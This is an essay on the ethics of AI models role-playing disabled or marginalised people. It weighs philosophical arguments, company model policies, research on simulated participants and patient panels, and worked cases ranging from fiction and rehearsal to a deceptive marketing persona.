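Neither Newsroom America's summary of the changes nor the notes on four earlier updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention playing a disabled or marginalised person. If OpenAI has a specific rule about this, it has not drawn attention to it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. A designer asking the model to play a blind tester would be a good example of a difficult case.

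Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, which it uses in training its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies more on rules of action.

The most relevant passage, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids Claude to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, or to deny being an AI to someone who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. But playing a character is not in itself lying. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic calls statements made in character "performative assertions". A novelist who asks a deaf character whether she is human, as part of the story, is probably not asking sincerely. These rules settle whether Claude may hide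 that it is an AI, but not whether an AI that admits to being one may speak as a deaf woman.

The closest equivalents from Google and Meta are rules for users. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids impersonating an individual in order to deceive. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of open models from 2025, forbids impersonating people without their consent and passing off the model's output as human. An invented blind woman is not an actual person, so the impersonation rules do not clearly apply to a model playing her. Meta's rule about passing off output as human applies only if someone presents her as real.

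### The case for declining

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of Native women's lives. At a 1988 book fair in Montreal, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because such books made it harder for Native authors to be heard, and she agreed.

Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects both the meaning of what they say and whether others believe it. She adds that privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often reinforced the oppression they meant to oppose. But she rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves, because silence can also abandon those who need an ally. She recommends that speakers examine their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, stay accountable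 for their words, and look at the actual effects.

This advice doesn't fit a chatbot well. A chatbot has no social position, and the text that shaped its portrayal of blindness may come largely from sighted writers. It also can't be accountable as Cameron was, by listening to the people it portrays and agreeing to move over. One reply is that the user is the real speaker and the model is only a writing tool, so the user should answer Alcoff's questions. That works for a novelist who edits every line, but less well for a manager who knows nothing about blindness and accepts the answer unchanged.

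Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to give someone too little credibility. Fricker includes cases where nobody asks certain people because others have already discounted their answers. A company that interviews sighted customers but simulates blind ones comes close to this, though its motive may be cost rather than prejudice.

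Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people struggle to make sense of an experience because society has no concept for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Such concepts often come from the people who need them, as the double empathy problem came from an autistic author. A model trained only on earlier text would probably have described failed conversations as autistic people's fault. Researchers would have been less likely to hear the new idea from that model than from autistic people.

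The people whose writing shaped a persona did not consent to this use of it. This objection is serious when a developer builds the persona from a few identifiable people's stories, but weak when it draws on millions of pages in which no individual is recognisable. A second objection, that nobody can consent on behalf of all blind people, is too broad because it would also forbid novels, textbooks and jokes about them.

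The argument that applies most directly to research is that replacing participants conflicts with the reasons for including them (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024, *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*). Similarly, even if a model could predict every vote, a government could not use the predictions instead of holding an election, because voting gives people power as well as recording what they want. One reply is that most surveys are unlike elections. Someone who rates toothpaste for a small fee gains little power by doing so and loses little if a model does it instead. The objection to replacing participants is stronger when they can change what happens, for example by vetoing a feature or deciding which treatment to study.

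To see how much depends on accuracy, imagine a model that could answer any question exactly as a particular blind person would.

| Argument for declining | What remains if the model is perfectly accurate |
|---|---|
| People will believe a false portrayal | Nothing |
| The speaker's position distorts the content (Alcoff) | Nothing |
| The speaker isn't accountable and crowds out others (Alcoff) | All of it |
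| Nobody asks the people concerned (Fricker) | All of it |
| The people behind the persona didn't consent | All of it, and it is worse if they are identifiable |
| Participants lose their part in the decision (Agnew and colleagues) | All of it |

The arguments for declining that still hold are mainly about people who would otherwise have taken part, or whose own words were used to create the persona. These arguments are much weaker when the model doesn't replace anyone.

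### The case for accepting

Fiction is the clearest example of such a use. Novelists have always written people unlike themselves, and a writing tool that refused to write deaf characters would lead to books without any. One objection is that a novelist's cliché affects one book, whereas thousands of writers who use the same model may all get the same proud, resilient deaf heroine. This is a good reason to ask for a more specific character and to edit the result, but a weak reason for the model to refuse, because those writers would then get no deaf heroine.

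Rehearsal has a similar advantage, because a clumsy remark to a chatbot hurts nobody. A trainee can practise a difficult conversation several times before having it with a real person. But the trainee may practise the wrong thing. Users of NeuroBridge, the training tool with a literal-minded character, often accepted its mistakes as plausible. Whether rehearsal helps therefore depends on what the trainee is trying to learn, since learning how autistic people react requires a much more accurate character than practising not to interrupt.

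Pilot studies and distressing questions are harder to judge, because real people might have taken part instead. A simulated pilot can remove bad questions before they waste a disabled participant's time, but a team short of money may treat the simulated pilot as the study itself. Using a model to spare people painful questions also makes a choice on their behalf. Some people who have survived abuse or attempted suicide want to be asked, and an ordinary consent process lets them decide. The most painful topics are also often those on which a wrong answer would do the most harm.

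Disabled people may also want characters like themselves, in a game or for company. They can judge the portrayal from their own experience and reject it. But they can only correct the errors they notice, and one autistic person's experience doesn't represent every autistic person's.

Refusal can also be insulting. If a model will play a hearing teenager but not a deaf one, it treats deafness as shameful. The model can still discuss deafness in the third person, so a critic could argue that the subject isn't taboo. Third-person discussion is enough to answer a question about hearing aids, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a story, especially when another user who asked for a hearing character got one.

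### Simulated patients

Health researchers in Britain involve patients and the public in planning their studies, which is called patient and public involvement and engagement. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* presents Panelyze, a system that simulates a panel of these participants. Its developers complain that real panels consist largely of articulate people from majority groups who are free to attend, while marginalised people are absent. Those who do attend often receive dense academic proposals that they can't easily influence.

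Panelyze uses Claude to create personas from under-represented groups and has a simulated involvement professional lead them in discussing a research plan. It also produces a score based on the UK's standards for public involvement. The developers describe it as a first pass that should improve later meetings with real people.

In *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026) accept the complaint but object to the solution. They identify four risks of using generative AI for this work: biased or invented content, training data that under-represents some groups, fewer contributions from patients, and less learning for researchers. They criticise claims that Panelyze's personas "embody" marginalised groups and provide insights from "lived experience", because nobody has lived the experience a persona describes. They also found no clear account of patients or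 the public having a substantial role in designing or evaluating the system.

Two of these objections would still apply if the technology improved. Real patients would still lose their place in the discussion, and researchers would learn less, because people who disagree with researchers in a meeting can change their questions and habits as well as their documents. Patients also benefit from being involved, for example by gaining confidence and contact with people in a similar situation. A simulated panel could write a perfectly accurate summary without providing any of these benefits.

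Lammons and colleagues also point out that when a group is missing from a panel, the usual causes are money, trust, language, timing and inaccessible meetings. Adding a simulated member of the group removes none of these causes and may make them easier to ignore. This concern applies well beyond medicine.

The paper by Lammons and colleagues is an argument and does not test Panelyze. Three of its four authors also work in patient involvement, a job that the simulated professional partly automates. The most useful evidence would be how many patients research teams invite before and after they start using such a system. Teams should hold better meetings with real people if Panelyze's developers are right, and fewer if Lammons and colleagues are right.

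Lammons and colleagues end with a checklist for anyone using generative AI in involvement work. Its main recommendations on simulated views are:

- If a person could answer a question from experience, put it to at least one patient or member of the public who has that experience.
- If AI generated the quotations in a proposal or report, ask a patient how their own experience relates to the project's questions.
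- Tell everyone involved where AI was used and where it wasn't.
- Have a person check and edit any material before sharing it.
- Do the task without AI if the effort of doing it would teach you something.

They also recommend using AI to bring people into the discussion, for example by captioning, translating, and helping neurodivergent participants who want to prepare what they will say.

The first recommendation is practical because even a small team can usually find one person. But Lammons and colleagues themselves warn against treating a single participant as representative of a varied group, and a team could follow the checklist exactly and still do that. "At least one" is best understood as a minimum for catching obvious errors.

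### Six fallacies

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) is about psychology and other behavioural research in general. The table illustrates each fallacy with an invented example of a simulated blind respondent.

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Equating word prediction with human intelligence | "It writes well about using a cane, so it understands what using one is like." |
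| Treating a model as the average human | "Without a persona, its answers are a typical person's." |
| Taking a match with human answers as an explanation | "It gave the same answers as blind people, so we can study it to find out why they gave them." |
| Anthropomorphising the model | "The form frustrated our blind tester." |
| Essentialising identities | "It answered as a blind person, so this is what blind people think." |
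| Substituting model data for human evidence | "We have 200 simulated answers, so we can cancel the survey." |

The third fallacy is easiest to commit after a successful test. The paper distinguishes functional equivalence, where a model and a person produce similar answers, from mechanistic equivalence, where they produce them by similar processes. A persona that correctly predicts which buttons blind customers will miss could be useful to a designer, but it would be poor evidence about how blind people search a page.

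The paper also separates technical limitations, which engineers may be able to fix, from conceptual ones, which come from the difference between statistical and biological intelligence. The limited variety of simulated answers is presumably a technical limitation, but the fact that no person experienced what the answers describe is a conceptual one.

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* recommends language models for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, provided that researchers validate the output against human data. A team that has already collected human answers doesn't need simulated ones, so the model saves work only if the team checks it on some questions or people and then relies on it for others. That is risky in research on small groups, because a model that does well on questions about shopping can still do badly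 on questions about blindness.

### Four ways to respond

A model can accept a persona request without comment, accept it but state a limit (for instance, that the character's reactions are guesses), or refuse it. It can also offer something else that serves the same purpose, such as a list of documented barriers instead of complaints written in the voice of a blind tester.

No published experiment seems to have compared these four responses for requests like the ones below. The judgements about them therefore rest on the arguments and evidence so far, and reasonable people could disagree with them.

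A model can state its limits with little effort, but the statement works only if it is specific and reaches the person who might be misled. For example, a designer can learn what to do next from "I haven't used your form with a screen reader", but not from "I may make mistakes". Stating a limit once is usually enough, because users soon stop reading a warning that appears in every message.

When a model reframes a request, it risks quietly answering a different question from the one the user asked. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's October 2026 rules under which the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". A model that reframes a request should therefore say so and let the user object.

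### Replacing blind survey respondents

A charity that can't afford a survey asks a model to answer 20 questions as 200 different blind adults. If the model fully complied, it would produce a convincing spreadsheet whose answers are probably too similar and partly reflect sighted people's ideas. Adding a warning would not help much, because it would stay in the chat while the spreadsheet went to the trustees, who might cut a service based on it.

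Reframing the request seems best. The model could explain the problem, look for existing surveys of blind people, shorten the questionnaire and check that it works with a screen reader. A shorter survey of 40 real people would be far more useful than one of 200 invented people. Refusing outright would avoid the bad data but leave the charity with no help, and the charity might then try another model.

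The charity could also combine a small real survey with a large simulated one. The model would predict the answers of the real respondents too, and the charity would use its errors on them to correct the simulated average. If the simulated sample is very large and matches the population, *n* real respondents then give an average as precise as

n ÷ (1 − r²)

respondents would give without the model. Here r² is the squared correlation between people's predicted and actual answers. In the general surveys that Ahn and colleagues examined, it ranged from 0.018 to 0.108. With those values, 100 real respondents would be worth between 102 and 112. The model would have to reach an r² of 0.5 to double their worth. At present, the charity would gain more by recruiting another dozen people.

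A model can reasonably accept a request when researchers are studying the simulated answers themselves, as Wang and colleagues did. Refusing every such request would make the model's faults harder to find.

### Piloting an interview guide

A student who plans to interview people with depression wants to try the questions on a simulated interviewee first. It seems right for the model to accept and state a limit. The student will still interview real people, and the practice could reveal that two questions overlap or that the interview takes twice as long as planned.

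The limit should be that a smooth simulated interview is no evidence that the questions are clear or kind. Language models answer nearly everything, at length and in good order, whereas a real interviewee may misunderstand a question, give a one-word answer or stop because answering hurts. The student could ask the model to be brief, wander off the subject and decline some questions, which would at least give them practice in responding when an interviewee does these things.

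Full acceptance would be only slightly worse, as long as the student already knows this. If the model instead reviewed the guide in writing, it would find many of the same faults in the wording, but the student would get no practice at listening. If the model refused, the first person to hear a badly worded question about suicide might be someone who had attempted it. Before the interviews begin, the student should also show the guide to at least one person who has had depression, in line with Lammons and colleagues' checklist.

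### Practising feedback to an autistic colleague

A manager who has to tell an autistic colleague that her reports are late might ask a model to play her in a rehearsal. If the model accepts without comment and has been told only that she is autistic, it will have to base the rest of the character on generalisations. The manager could then go into the meeting expecting her to take everything literally, and talk to her accordingly.

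It would work better for the model to accept the request but reframe it. The model could ask how this colleague usually communicates, whether she prefers written notes and how she has responded to feedback before. It could then play someone with those habits, without using the diagnosis. NeuroBridge's developers also avoided mentioning autism to their model. The manager also wouldn't have to type a colleague's private medical information into a chatbot.

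The model should warn the manager that the colleague may react quite differently. It could also suggest asking her how she likes to receive feedback, which would be more informative than any rehearsal. Refusing would protect nobody, since the meeting will happen anyway and the manager will be less prepared for it.

### Writing a deaf character

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a chapter narrated by a deaf 16-year-old who has just failed her driving test. Full acceptance, with no warning inside the story, is the best of the four responses because readers know that a novel is invented, the chapter doesn't take the place of evidence from deaf people, and the novelist can rewrite it.

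After the chapter, the model could add a short note about choices the novelist may want to check with deaf readers, such as whether the girl signs, speaks or does both, and how much she can follow when several people talk at once. The novelist can ignore the note, like any ordinary editorial suggestion. The chapter is about a driving test, so the model should not return to the girl's deafness in every paragraph. That would repeat the fault of the simulated queer patients, who kept discussing their identity.

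Replacing the chapter with an essay on deaf culture would be unhelpful, and refusing would suggest that deaf girls don't belong in novels. If publishers filled their lists with such books and bought fewer by deaf authors, the Native writers' request to Anne Cameron would apply. But publishers make that choice, and a model can't prevent it by refusing one chapter.

### An autistic companion for an autistic user

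An autistic adult asks for a companion who is also autistic, because they find talking to most people tiring. The user is well placed to judge whether the character is realistic, and the character doesn't take a real person's place on a panel. A flat refusal would be hard to justify if other users can have companions who resemble them.

The model can play an autistic character who is direct, skips small talk and shares the user's interest in old maps, but giving the character a past is more of a problem. If the user asks how the character coped with its first job and the model answers that wearing headphones in meetings solved everything, the user may take this as another autistic person's experience and do the same. The model should therefore accept the role, but explain at the start that it is an AI and that the character's memories are fiction. When real decisions come up, it can step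 out of the role and pass on what autistic people have written about them.

The user may want only the manner, not an invented diagnosis. In that case, a reframed answer, in which the model speaks plainly as itself, would serve just as well. The model can offer both the role-play and the reframed answer and let the user choose. It should also offer a choice of tone, since the autistic interviewees in the study by Wohn and colleagues disagreed about whether cautious advice was supportive or infantilising.

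Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude has to admit to being an AI if the user sincerely asks. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A companion could follow this by taking an interest in the user's friends, and by mentioning autistic groups if the user would like to meet people. It shouldn't nag, because the user asked for company and may already have friends. OpenAI further restricts role-play and relationships for teenagers, including a ban on sexualised or violent immersive role-play, so the answer may be different for a 15-year-old.

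### An account that poses as a disabled person

A company asks a model to write daily posts as "Dana", an invented blind mother of two who recommends its kitchen gadgets. The company says nobody must find out that she isn't real. The model should refuse, because the readers haven't agreed to role-play and some may buy a talking scale because they believe another blind person relies on it.

Accepting with a stated limit fails because only the company would see the limit, and it already knows. A label that readers can see would remove most of the deception, though critics still objected to Meta's character Liv, which was labelled as an AI. A better way to reframe the request would be to offer openly commercial posts in the company's own name, or to suggest paying blind cooks to review the gadgets. Greater accuracy makes this request worse, because a more believable Dana would deceive more people.

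Anthropic's rule against letting people think they are talking with a person covers Dana's replies to customers. OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the October 2026 version, prohibit "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That would clearly cover a thousand fake disabled voters but perhaps not one fake cook. OpenAI also requires models acting on a user's behalf to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. A company could not avoid this rule just by describing Dana's live account as a test.

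However, a real blind mother might use almost the same words to ask for help with a post about her new scale, and the model can't check whether she is blind. It should help her unless something else in the conversation shows that the account is fake, such as an instruction to hide that the author is invented. Demanding proof of her blindness would subject her to the same suspicion that people with low vision already face when they don't carry a cane.
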